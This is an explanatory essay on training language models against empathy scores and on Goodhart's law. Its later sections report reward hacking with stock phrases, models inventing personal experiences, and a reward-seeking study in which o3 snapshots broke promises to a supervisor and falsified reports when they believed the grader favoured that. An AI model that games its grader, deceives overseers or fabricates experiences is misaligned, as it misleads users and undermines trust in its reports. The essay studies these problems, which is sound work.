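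Kumar and colleagues take the opposite view in Lend an Ear, their 2025 rating scheme. One of its six questions is how far the supporter shifted the focus to themselves, and a high rating counts as a fault. The sentence about anxiety attacks is entirely about the supporter, so it would probably score badly. Kumar and colleagues also found that raters disagreed about self-disclosure under EPITOME. One reply to someone who wrote about being alone included "I reconnected with an old friend", which a crowdworker cited as a strong interpretation. The experts rated the interpretation weak and cited a different phrase, "Being alone is difficult". A policy trained on EPITOME could therefore learn a habit that Lend an Ear penalizes. Neither scheme includes a question about whether the supporter's story is true.

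It matters whether a story of shared experience is true, because readers learn from it. In one exchange that Kumar and colleagues reproduce, a Reddit user said they felt nothing after a grandfather's death. Someone replied that they had felt the same and that "it caught up with me eventually". That is useful to know, but it would be misleading if it hadn't happened.

Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, studied 1,000 replies from forums for people who care for relatives with dementia. Many contained practical lessons, such as one from a caregiver who had thought turning off the stove would be enough until their mother found another way to use it. The researchers then prompted three language models to respond as peers. LLaMA-3.1-8B sometimes claimed, "I've been in similar situations". MedGemma mostly reflected the caregiver's feelings back.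 GPT-4o-mini wrote that many caregivers share such feelings, which suggests that a model can offer reassurance without inventing a past.

Some models invent personal experiences without being told to. Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, reports made-up pets, a working-class childhood and a recent breakup. These inventions appeared in about 40% of turns when the conversation invited the model to share something in return, and a single instruction removed them. The study is one author's work with small models, so the rate may not hold elsewhere.

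A model that makes up a personal story can show expressed, perceived and even functional empathy, since choosing a fitting story requires reading the user well. The story is dishonest, but none of the four senses of empathy requires honesty. The model could also pass some of the checks that Cronbach and Meehl recommend. For example, if empathy should lead people to reveal more, false disclosures may have the same effect. Goel and colleagues cite research in which a single self-disclosure by a chatbot led users to disclose more about themselves.

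### Whether an analog is enough

Perhaps a model needs only its own version of the construct. Lin proposes "computational analogs", which play the same role in a theory as the original constructs but may rely on a different mechanism. For example, conscientiousness in a language model might mean well-organized answers, though it cannot mean self-discipline. An analog of empathy might be a process that registers the user's state and adjusts the reply to it, so that the user feels understood.

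Under this proposal, researchers would not claim that a model feels empathy, and they would usually avoid the word "empathy" as well. In the 2026 workflow, Lin advises researchers to name the behavior they measured unless they have reason to say more. They should describe patterns as "analogous" only if they argue for some continuity with the human construct, and use the human term only if they have shown that the measurements are equivalent, which researchers rarely do. By this rule, a company that trained a model on EPITOME scores would report only that the model names people's emotions more often.

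Lin also leaves open what would show that an analog preserves a construct's explanatory structure "rather than merely relabeling surface text regularities". Lin's sketch of an anxiety analog, which consists of uncertainty markers, negative language and hesitation, comes close to such relabeling. The fixed responder would have an analog of empathy if a list of phrases were enough, but not if the analog had to play the role that understanding plays in people. Under that stricter requirement, the proposal amounts to a call for functional empathy.

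### Whether expression is all that users need

Nielsen says bluntly in *Artificial Empathy* that the source of empathy doesn't matter if the effect on the recipient is good. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Michael Inzlicht, Cameron, D'Cruz and Bloom, more carefully proposes that AI's expressions of empathy could improve human welfare, while acknowledging serious pitfalls.

In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), people with a psychology background and three language models replied to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Raters judged the models' replies more empathic than the human ones, by 0.37 to 0.45 standard deviations. Users can also value expressions of empathy without believing that the chatbot feels it. Interview participants who called chatbots' empathy a simulation did not dismiss all of it, and they judged what a chatbot does separately from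 what goes on inside it.

But if empathic words are justified by their benefits to users, they are only a means to those benefits. A developer who relies on this argument has to find out how recipients feel, and can't just ask experts, because their ratings only weakly match those of the people seeking support. The benefits also have to persist when users know they are talking to a chatbot, so ratings from people who didn't know the source may overstate how well it will comfort users who do.

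The argument is also weaker for people in unusual situations. Most people who miss a promotion are disappointed, so the fixed responder would comfort them just as well as the attentive one would and could earn a high average rating. But it would also comfort the woman who was relieved, for a disappointment she didn't feel.

In Chen's more serious example, "I'm here with you" is harmless to someone with plenty of support but may make an isolated person more dependent on the chatbot. Chen had two LLM judges rate 84 replies on a seven-point scale, from sending the user toward other people to presenting the model as their only support. All the replies fell in the middle of the scale. The judges differed by an average of 1.07 points when they saw only the reply, and seeing the whole conversation barely reduced this, to 1.06. Chen suggests that judging these replies requires knowing about the user's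 life outside the conversation. The test was small, and the judges may have been poor, but if Chen is right, no score based on the conversation alone can reliably show whether such a reply is good for the user.

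## Why a valid measure can fail as a target

A score may track empathy well in the text researchers tested it on but badly in the text a model writes after being trained to raise that score. Donald Campbell, who had devised the multitrait-multimethod matrix with Fiske, described the general problem in the 1970s. He argued, in what is now called Campbell's law, that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it and distort whatever it was supposed to monitor. For example, he thought achievement tests could be good indicators of what pupils knew as long as teachers taught normally, but that once teachers aimed at the scores, the scores meant less and the teaching got worse.

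The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar remark about monetary policy in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him as saying that statistical patterns tend to break down when someone puts pressure on them "for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, can't be true of every measure. Lambert's thermostat has a target temperature, and its reading stays accurate because the thermostat can change it only by heating the room.

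An empathy score is less secure, for reasons that form an argument:

1. Researchers validated the score on text that people wrote for other purposes.
2. In that text, the markers that raise the score went with empathy.
3. Training can increase the markers by means other than making the policy more empathic.
4. Those means are often cheaper, in that they take a smaller change to the policy.
5. So the score becomes a worse guide to empathy as optimization pressure grows.

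Each step is open to objections, and some of them are good.

### Validity among human writers

The volunteers on TalkLife wrote to help someone, and perhaps to get likes and followers, not to score well on EPITOME. But a developer who uses the score as a reward can also have people label the policy's own replies during training and retrain the scorer on the new labels, so that the evidence of validity covers the policy's current replies. This helps, but it is expensive, and the policy keeps changing between rounds of labeling. The new labels also miss whatever the old ones missed. If raters couldn't tell whether a volunteer had guessed someone's feelings correctly, they can't tell whether the policy has either.

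One could also argue that the markers did not track empathy even among volunteers, since replies with strong explorations drew fewer likes than replies without them. If so, the score was already a poor measure of empathy before training began.

A more serious objection is that a developer who wants only expressed empathy can ignore the rest of the argument, because the markers of empathy are then the construct itself. But most developers presumably want something more, such as users who feel understood.

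### Other ways to raise the score

Sharma and colleagues' scorer was nearly as accurate without the seeker's post, so a policy could raise its score with sentences that have little to do with the post. This problem also occurs in practice, as some empathy models ended up repeating stock phrases.

Reinforcement learning can favor such sentences because it takes no account of why a reply scored well. It makes high-scoring replies more likely, along with the features they happen to have. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to follow how a trait spreads through a population. In the simplest case, where only selection changes the trait, the equation is

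Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the level of the trait in an individual, w is the individual's reproductive success, and bars mark averages. If more successful individuals tend to have more of the trait, its average level rises. In training, the individuals are replies, and a reply's success is how much more likely training makes it.

The study simulates a very small policy that chose from a fixed list of actions for each prompt. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the trait was only correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when its correlation with the reward was positive and less common when it was negative. In the same way, exclamation marks could become more common in a policy rewarded for empathy because its warmer replies happened to contain them.

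Understanding could spread in the same way, though, which is a good reason to doubt that training mostly produces empty markers. If the replies that best fit the seeker's situation also tend to contain more of the phrases that score well, training could improve the fit even if the scorer couldn't detect it.

Some evidence suggests that rewarding good traits can have broad benefits. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning that targeted traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios produced gains that extended beyond the training domains and persisted under adversarial pressure. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. Both studies measured success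 with further tests, which show that the gains were not confined to one score but are weaker evidence about why the policies improved.

A richer score could also remove the other ways of raising it. For example, a reward could check every guess about the seeker's feelings against a private record of what the seeker feels. A stock phrase would then earn nothing unless it was true of that person, so the policy would have to read people accurately to score well. This objection succeeds in principle, but a score usually leaves something out, and policies have found ways to exploit learned empathy scorers. Much therefore depends on how easy the remaining loopholes are to exploit.

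### A worked example

Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that a policy can raise its score by understanding the user better (u) or by adding stock phrases (p). Both start at zero, and the scorer cannot distinguish them, so the score is u + p. Understanding helps the user, while a few stock phrases do almost no harm. But that harm grows with the square of their number, so the true value to the user is u − 0.1p².

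Changing the policy takes effort, and the effort counts against the score. Training maximizes

u + p − (2u² + p²/2)/s

where s is the optimization pressure. The effort term does the job of the KL penalty from the training formula, with 1/s in place of β, so a larger s lets the policy move further from where it started. Understanding is the expensive option. The first full point of score costs 2 units of effort if it comes from understanding and half a unit if it comes from phrases.

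At the maximum, a small increase in either understanding or phrases adds as much to the penalty as to the score. This gives 4u/s = 1 for understanding and p/s = 1 for phrases, so u = s/4 and p = s.

| Pressure (s) | Understanding (u) | Phrases (p) | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −0.60 |

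The score doubles each time the pressure doubles. The true value peaks at about 0.16 at a pressure of 1.25, falls to zero at 2.5, and is negative beyond that. The score doesn't show where this peak is, because it rises steadily throughout. At a pressure of 0.5, a small increase in the score raises the true value by 0.12 units per point, while at a pressure of 2 it lowers the true value by the same amount.

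Understanding also improves throughout. The policy at s = 4 understands users eight times as well as the one at s = 0.5, but it is the worst of the four to talk to. A developer who tested only whether the policy understood users better would conclude that training had worked.

Understanding may be the easier option, because a large language model already has a great deal of information about what people feel and only has to use it. If the two difficulties are swapped, u becomes s and p becomes s/4, and the true value keeps rising until s reaches 80. The argument may therefore have little practical force for a policy that can already read people well.

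A better scorer has a similar effect. If it gives each stock phrase half a point instead of a whole one, the true value peaks at s = 5 instead of s = 1.25, and the peak is four times as high. The true value still falls eventually unless the scorer gives phrases no points, but a good enough scorer can delay the fall until the pressure is higher than any developer would want to use.

The other solution is to optimize lightly. Any optimization pressure below 2.5 leaves the user better off than no training would. Knowing when to stop is difficult, because the developer can see the score but not the true value.

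### Overoptimization in real training

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an early study of this problem, Gao and colleagues (2022) used one reward model, the "gold standard", in place of people, because measuring what people really prefer takes a great many labels. They trained other reward models on its labels and then optimized policies against these imperfect copies. At each stage, they compared the copy's score with the gold score.

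They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n replies and keeps the one that scores highest. Too much of either eventually lowered the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is not the strength of the KL penalty. The curve rises, peaks and falls. With natural logarithms, the gain has vanished entirely once d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

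In the worked example, the true value is d(0.32 − 0.16d), where d is the square root of the effort, so it also rises at first and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments of which reply was better in place of the gold score. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the results well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form used in the worked example.

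These curves concern general preferences between replies, and the "true" score came from another model. They do not show where the peak would be for empathy, or that optimization would reach a peak for every reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term "overoptimization" only for the range where a higher proxy score strictly lowers the true one. In the worked example, that range begins at s = 1.25. Below that, the policy has improved, but by less than the proxy score suggests.

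El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish between a weak form of the law, in which optimizing a measure too much is useless for the true goal, and a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tails of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how common very large errors are. If a scorer often overrates replies slightly but almost never by a lot, its highest-scoring replies will mostly be good. If it gives a few dreadful replies enormous scores, optimizing hard for the score will lead to those replies. Average accuracy on a test set is a poor guide to this risk, because rare errors hardly change the average.

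Developers can stay on the safe side of the peak by keeping the policy close to its starting point, though this has drawbacks. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) studies why models sometimes drift into strange, seemingly nonsensical language in their written reasoning when training rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. Koller proves that limiting the drift also limits the expected reward. In Koller's experiments, however, drift appeared only on novel tasks, where training could not simply draw the target behavior out of the starting model. Starting models can already write sympathetic replies, so an empathy reward may need less pressure than a reward for solving new kinds of problems.

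A small KL budget doesn't guarantee that the policy will change in the intended way. The 2024 study of direct methods found that policies with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. Light training on an empathy score could likewise make a policy slightly wordier and more effusive without making it better at understanding people.

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes. Each variant could affect an empathy score.

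| Variant | What goes wrong | Example with empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score differs from the goal, so choosing high scores also means choosing errors in their favor | A developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 replies, which came first partly because the scorer overrated it |
| Extremal | The score and the goal are related differently at the extremes | Volunteers who name one feeling have usually understood the post, but that is no guide to a reply that names a feeling in every sentence |
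| Causal | The score and the goal go together, but raising one does not raise the other | Volunteers with time to spare ask more questions and also read more carefully, but adding questions to a policy's replies does not make it read carefully |
| Adversarial | An agent games the score | A policy works out what its judge is looking for and writes for the judge |

*Embedded Agency* treats the regressional variant as the easiest to handle, because a developer who knows roughly how unreliable a score is can discount very high values. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate, because a policy may behave well throughout the tested range and then change sharply outside it.

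The stock phrases in the worked example combine the causal and extremal variants. Adding phrases raises the score without improving understanding, and the harm becomes serious only when there are many of them. This can happen even if the policy has no representation of a scorer. The adversarial variant requires one, and until recently there was little direct evidence that this variant occurred in language model training.

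### Policies that follow their grader

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. A model is reward hacking if it gets a high reward by doing something its designers did not intend. It is reward-seeking if it reasons about what will get a high reward and acts on that. A policy that writes "This must be terrifying" out of trained habit, whatever the user's situation, is reward hacking but not reward-seeking. The reverse is true of a policy that gives an attentive reply because it expects the judge to check for attentiveness.

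These two policies would fail in different circumstances. The first would use its phrase everywhere, so anyone who read enough transcripts would notice. The second would behave well as long as it expected a competent judge, and transcripts from those cases would not show what it would do otherwise.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell such policies apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, changed what a model believed about its grader (the automated process that scores its work in training) and checked whether its behavior changed too. They used snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

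In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model snapshot on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described these preferences but never showed a model acting on them, so neither copy could imitate an example. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool during a coding task that they could complete only by using it.

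Among copies of a late snapshot, the one that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the one that believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further reinforcement learning had apparently made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought the grader would reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

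Højmark and colleagues also used matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the later snapshots leaned further toward the grader's supposed preference than the earlier ones did, though the trend was clear on some evaluations and mixed on others. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership instead, the balance between the two changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that the later snapshots leaned toward the grader just because they absorbed the documents better in general.

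The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Reinforcement learning can evidently teach a model to follow its grader, but it doesn't always do so.

Varied training may make this more likely. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model that compares reasoning about reward with habits that earn reward without such reasoning. In the model, more diverse training favors the reasoning, even if it is rare at the start. The paper offers this as a hypothesis. It is plausible because a trick that works on one grader may fail on another, while working out what the current grader rewards is useful with all of them. Replacing a single empathy scorer with many different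 ones would reduce the reward for stock phrases, but might also increase the reward for thinking about the scorers.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a way to quantify such claims. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it on several training pipelines and models. Applied to empathy, it might help establish whether a policy's stock phrases spread because they were rewarded themselves or because they occurred alongside something else that was rewarded. Changing how the scorer rates the phrases would address the first cause but might do little about the second.

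None of this work measured empathy. Højmark and colleagues suggest that reward-seeking can vary with the setting. A model might reason about graders during programming tasks but rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat. They also suggest that a model trained on human preferences could be most alert to rewards in conversation. Their method could help show which pattern applies to a model rewarded for empathy. Researchers could teach one copy of the model that its grader rewards comforting words and users want accurate ones, and teach another copy the reverse. They could then test whether each copy gives a person in distress what the grader rewards or what users want.

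## Rewarding the communication mechanisms of empathy

In 2021, researchers who had developed EPITOME trained a language model, PARTNER, to raise the EPITOME score of replies written by volunteers on TalkLife. *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* describes the system, which was meant to suggest edits to the volunteers rather than talk to people in distress itself. PARTNER is a small model adapted from GPT-2, and a current chatbot would write far better replies. It is still worth studying closely because the paper gives the full formula for the reward and reports what changed when the developers removed parts of that reward.

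### How PARTNER edits a reply

One post in the paper reads, "I can't deal with this part of my bipolar. I need help." A volunteer replied, "Don't worry! Try to relax. Anyone you can talk to?" A good rewrite drops "Don't worry!", opens with "Being manic is no fun. It's scary!", adds that the volunteer is sorry, and keeps the rest.

PARTNER reads the post together with two sentences of the reply at a time. It can insert a sentence in any of three places, replace either of the two sentences, or stop. It also writes the new sentence.

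The developers had no large collection of replies paired with better versions, so they created pairs by making existing replies worse. They took TalkLife replies containing a sentence that the EPITOME classifier scored at 2 or more, deleted that sentence, and trained the model to put it back. Even this supervised stage therefore used the classifier's scores to determine which sentences counted as empathic. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning for 20,000 steps, making an edit more likely if its reward was above the average of the previous 100 rewards and less likely if it was below.

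### Four terms in the reward

The reward for an edit is

r = 1.0·r_e + 10.0·r_f + 0.1·r_c + 0.1·r_m

In the four terms, S is the seeker's post, R is the original reply and R′ is the edited one.

- Change in empathy: r_e = f(R′) − f(R), where f is the classifier's total from 0 to 6.
- Fluency: r_f = p(R′)^(1/N), where p is the probability that GPT-2 gives the whole reply and N is its number of words. This guards against ungrammatical replies such as "Scary it is manic being".
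- Coherence: r_c is the average probability, according to another classifier, that the new sentence belongs with the sentences around it. This guards against putting "Congrats on your job promotion" into a reply about losing a job.
- Mutual information: r_m = 0.5·log p(R′|S) + 0.5·log p(S|R′), which is higher when the post and the reply predict each other well. This guards against generic replies such as "I understand how you feel".

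Any decent reply has to be fluent and coherent, whether or not it is empathic, but specificity is more closely related to empathy. The developers point out that a model could turn every reply into "That must have been really hard for you" and seem to have solved the task. They also say that empathy depends on fitting the reply to what the particular seeker feels. The classifier's score mostly leaves out this fit, so r_m compensates for a missing part of the construct.

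The fix is also a proxy. Its first half rises when the reply is likely to follow the post, but stock phrases are likely to follow almost any post. Its second half rises when the post is easy to guess from the reply, and a policy can achieve that by repeating the seeker's words without understanding them.

A term added to fix a flaw in the reward also needs enough weight to affect the model's behavior. The developers chose the weights by trying 0.1, 1 and 10 for each term. Coherence is a probability, so with a weight of 0.1 it can never change the reward by more than 0.1, while a sentence that adds one weak mechanism earns a full point. A new sentence could therefore be completely incoherent with the sentences around it and still increase the reward.

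### What the results support

The developers compared the full system with versions that lacked one part. They measured diversity by dividing the number of different word pairs by the total number of words, so a model that repeats the same phrases scores low.

| Version | Rise in empathy score | Diversity | Specificity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.75 | 0.424 | 0.9027 | 0.2935 |
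| Full PARTNER | 1.64 | 0.381 | 0.9052 | 0.3030 |
| Without the coherence term | 1.61 | 0.384 | 0.9055 | 0.3005 |
| Without the mutual information term | 1.61 | 0.386 | 0.9045 | 0.3078 |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the rise in the empathy score. However, the same classifier produced both the reward and this headline score, so the rise does not show that the replies became more empathic. Diversity fell by about a tenth over the same stage, but longer replies also lower the diversity measure, so the fall is only weak evidence of repetition.

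At the weights used, the mutual information and coherence terms barely affected the qualities they were meant to protect. Without the mutual information term, specificity was almost the same and diversity was slightly higher. Removing the coherence term lowered coherence by 0.0025. PARTNER's fairly varied language probably comes more from the supervised stage.

Comparisons with other systems show how much a model could raise the score with stock phrases. MIME, an earlier model for empathic conversation, raised it by 1.21 with a diversity of only 0.020. One of its replies was "That is awful, i am sorry to hear that." BART, a general text model that the developers trained on the same rewriting task, had the most varied output of the systems they tested, but it lowered the score by 0.06. PARTNER raised the score more than MIME did and its output was more varied, so it was not simply repeating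 one phrase.

Some evidence did not depend on the classifier. Six graduate students in clinical psychology compared pairs of replies and found PARTNER's more empathic and more specific than every baseline's. They preferred rewrites by human experts to PARTNER's about 80 to 90% of the time, and the exceptions were typically replies that the expert had left unchanged. PARTNER's wording was also slightly closer to the experts' after reinforcement learning, when a standard measure of overlap with their rewrites rose from 0.128 to 0.139, or about 9%.

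Training on the EPITOME score produced a system that trained people preferred to the alternatives available in 2021, which supports using the score as a rough target. But the experts' lead shows how much the score left out, and one of the paper's showcase examples suggests what was missing. A seeker wrote that they took their friends' criticism too personally and were sick of being so paranoid. PARTNER added that it was hard to be with "such people" when they behaved like that. This shifted the blame from the seeker's paranoia to the friends, a mistake that EPITOME does not penalize.

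### The phrases behind the score

PARTNER's developers knew that generic replies were a danger. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2023) later showed in *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context* how readily the EPITOME classifier accepts them. They built a simple model that is not given the seeker's post and only checks whether a reply resembles known empathic phrases. It performed about as well overall as the EPITOME classifier. Matching a few phrases per mechanism, such as "I'm sorry" for emotional reactions and "What happened?" for explorations, was sometimes enough to pick out the words that express empathy.

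They then put these phrases into conversations where they mostly made no sense. They took 1,000 conversations from a collection of small talk and 1,000 from a technical support forum for Ubuntu, a computer operating system.

| Mechanism | Small talk labeled empathic | Ubuntu support labeled empathic |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 997 of 1,000 | 992 of 1,000 |
| Explorations | 969 | 994 |
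| Interpretations | 695 | 444 |
| Interpretations, always using "I feel the same way" | 990 | 989 |

Some of these labels are less absurd than they look, since "What happened?" is a natural question to ask someone whose computer has crashed, but it does not explore anyone's feelings. A policy trained against this classifier could earn rewards for all three mechanisms with replies that do not depend on the post, and the mutual information term would have been the main thing discouraging this.

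### When people judged the replies

A randomized trial gives a better idea of whether people found the higher-scoring replies more empathic. In *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) asked 300 TalkLife supporters to write ten replies each. About half had access to HAILEY, a system that used an improved version of PARTNER to suggest sentences they could insert, edit or ignore. In a side experiment, another 30 supporters could see the classifier's scores for their drafts but got no suggested wording. The researchers also had PARTNER write replies alone. Other TalkLife users judged which replies were more empathic and whether a person or a computer had written them.

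| Who wrote the replies | EPITOME score | Preferred as more empathic | Judged human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters alone | 1.48 | 37.4% | 69.6% |
| Supporters with suggestions | 1.77 | 46.9% | 65.4% |
| PARTNER alone | 2.10 | 48.2% | 36.5% |
| Supporters who could see their scores | 2.24 | 37.9% | not reported |

The suggestions seem to have helped. The score and the raters' preference rose together, and the score rose most among supporters who said they found replying hard, from 1.25 to 1.74. The supporters chose which suggestions to keep, and very few consulted the system for every post and always used its suggestions. Their judgment may have filtered out sentences that would have scored well on the classifier but did not suit the seeker.

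PARTNER alone scored another 0.33 points higher, but raters did not significantly prefer its replies to those of supporters with suggestions. Sharma and colleagues say that its high score is probably due to training on the same scoring function. A higher score without a significant preference among raters is roughly what overoptimization produces. The evidence is limited because the groups also differed in who wrote the replies, and raters may have marked PARTNER down for sounding like a machine.

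The supporters who could see their scores got the highest scores of all, yet raters preferred their replies less often than those written with suggestions. Sharma and colleagues think that seeing the score may have led people to concentrate on raising it. No reinforcement learning was involved, so the result suggests that the weakness lies in the score and not only in how language models optimize it, though with only 30 people this is far from certain.

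One supporter complained that the suggestions "would consistently assume I've been through the same thing". EPITOME gives credit for mentioning shared experiences, so a policy can earn reward by suggesting such mentions to all supporters, whether or not they have had the experience.

### Matching a human reply instead of maximizing the score

A developer can also use the same taxonomy without always rewarding more empathy. In *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built EmpRL, which rewards a model for matching the level of empathy a person expressed in the same conversation. They trained a classifier for each EPITOME mechanism on replies from Reddit. They then trained T5, a small language model, on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of everyday conversations in which one person describes an emotional situation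 and another responds.

For each conversation, the classifiers grade the human's reply as showing no, weak or strong use of each mechanism. They then estimate the probability that the model's reply has the same grade. The empathy reward is

R = exp(−Σ CE_i)

where CE_i, the cross-entropy for mechanism i, is minus the logarithm of that probability. The exponential undoes the logarithms, so the reward is simply the three probabilities multiplied together. If each is 0.9, the reward is about 0.73. If one falls to 0.1, it is about 0.08. A strong emotional reaction therefore cannot make up for the wrong grade elsewhere, and adding "I know how you feel" lowers the reward if the human's reply contained no interpretation.

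This removes the incentive to pile on markers. Diversity had fallen with PARTNER, but here the share of distinct word pairs rose from 25.2% to 29.0%. The reward alone did not keep the language fluent, however. When Ma and colleagues removed the KL penalty, fluency got steadily worse, and they reported that version after 600 steps instead of 1,600.

The evidence on empathy has the same weakness as PARTNER's, because the same classifiers supplied both the reward and the measure of improvement. On that measure, agreement between the grades of the generated replies and those of the human replies rose from 65.7 to 69.4, where 100 is perfect agreement. Three graduate students from the researchers' own group also rated EmpRL 3.73 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 3.20 for a version of Llama 3 trained for the task. They did not rate T5 before reinforcement learning, so their scores don't isolate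 the effect of the empathy reward.

The raters gave ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, the highest rating, 4.19. In 100 direct comparisons with EmpRL, ChatGPT won 44, lost 10 and tied 46. But its agreement with the human replies was 64.8, lower than T5's before any reinforcement learning. If the raters were right, matching the human replies is not a good way to be empathic.

The human replies suggest why. In one conversation, someone complains that a neighbor with an aggressive dog kept them from taking their own dogs out before work. The target human reply is "Maybe you should start a petition in the neighborhood to kick her out." Under EPITOME, this is plain advice and would score 0 on all three mechanisms, so a model that matched it perfectly would show no empathy. ChatGPT's reply, which began with "That's frustrating" and suggested talking to the neighbor, is surely better but matches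 the target less closely.

With matching, much of the problem therefore becomes choosing the reference. A policy trained to match ordinary TalkLife replies would learn to express very little empathy, because those replies average only about 1.1 out of 6. Expert replies would make a better target, but they are expensive, and PARTNER's developers collected only 180. Even a good reference fixes only the amount of empathy, because the reward compares grades, not content. For example, someone remarked that the toy store chain Toys-R-Us had shut down, without mentioning sorrow or kids. EmpRL answered, "You must be really sorry", and asked where else they could take the kids.

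Other researchers have used similarity to human replies as a test. Lee (2022), in *Does GPT-3 Generate Empathetic Dialogues?*, introduced DIFF-EPITOME, which compares a model's EPITOME scores with those of human replies. *EmPO* (2024) used this measure to evaluate a model trained on preferences between replies. It concluded that the method brought replies closer to the human ones, but that training on EmpatheticDialogues alone would not produce more empathic replies in every setting. Its human raters also tended to prefer longer replies, so their judgments need careful interpretation too.

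### What happens without a patch

PARTNER's extra reward terms made little measurable difference, but an added term can be essential when the policy is already exploiting the flaw it corrects. Law, Hu and colleagues (2022) give a clear example in *A Multilingual Virtual Guide for Self-Attachment Technique*. They built a Mandarin chatbot for a self-help therapy in which people imagine caring for themselves as children. They used reinforcement learning to rewrite the chatbot's standard lines more empathetically, with a reward that combined empathy, fluency and faithfulness to the original meaning. The empathy classifier used its own three-level scale rather than EPITOME.

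The fluency term included a penalty for every repeated word, except very common ones. When the researchers removed this penalty, the model began repeating keywords and empathetic terms to exploit the other rewards. They report no figures for how often this happened.

The reward may have encouraged repetition. It used the classifier's raw output for "highly empathetic", which has no upper limit, so a second or third empathetic word could keep raising it. EPITOME gives at most 2 points per mechanism, which limits how much repetition can raise the score. Fluency scores based on how predictable the text is may not do much to discourage repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

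A penalty for repeated words also doesn't stop a model from adding synonyms. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name people's emotions and rewarded it for matching a reference list. The model produced long lists of different emotion words, because extra synonyms weren't penalized and each new word might match. The researchers reduced the reward for lists longer than the reference. Under one version of the penalty, a list twice as long as the reference keeps half its reward.

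Law and colleagues also tested their chatbot on 42 people over five days. Of those who used the version with reinforcement learning, 85% agreed that it came across as highly empathetic, compared with 86% for a version with supervised training and 88% for an earlier English chatbot that used neither method. Reinforcement learning therefore brought no visible gain in empathy as users judged it. It did better on fluency, with 96% agreeing that the replies sounded natural, compared with 77% for supervised training. The groups were small, and because the researchers had inspected every line before anyone saw it, the trial does not show how the policy would behave without that check.

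### What is left of the taxonomy

EPITOME's three mechanisms have held up as a description of what supportive people do in writing. Sharma and colleagues taught them to supporters at the start of the HAILEY trial. Replies from the group that received no suggestions averaged 1.48 for empathy, compared with 1.11 for existing TalkLife replies to the same posts. Some of that difference may come from who volunteered. Still, the advice to react, interpret and explore is sensible, because following it usually requires thinking about the post.

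The sum of the three grades has worked less well as a reward target because it rewards more of all three mechanisms. Interpretations are still the most valuable part to reward because they are claims about the person that could be checked, but none of these systems checked them against what the person felt.

The problem of relying on one number goes beyond EPITOME. *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems* (Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 21 systems and found that studies tended to rely on a single empathy score that other researchers could not reproduce and that did not reflect empathy's several dimensions.

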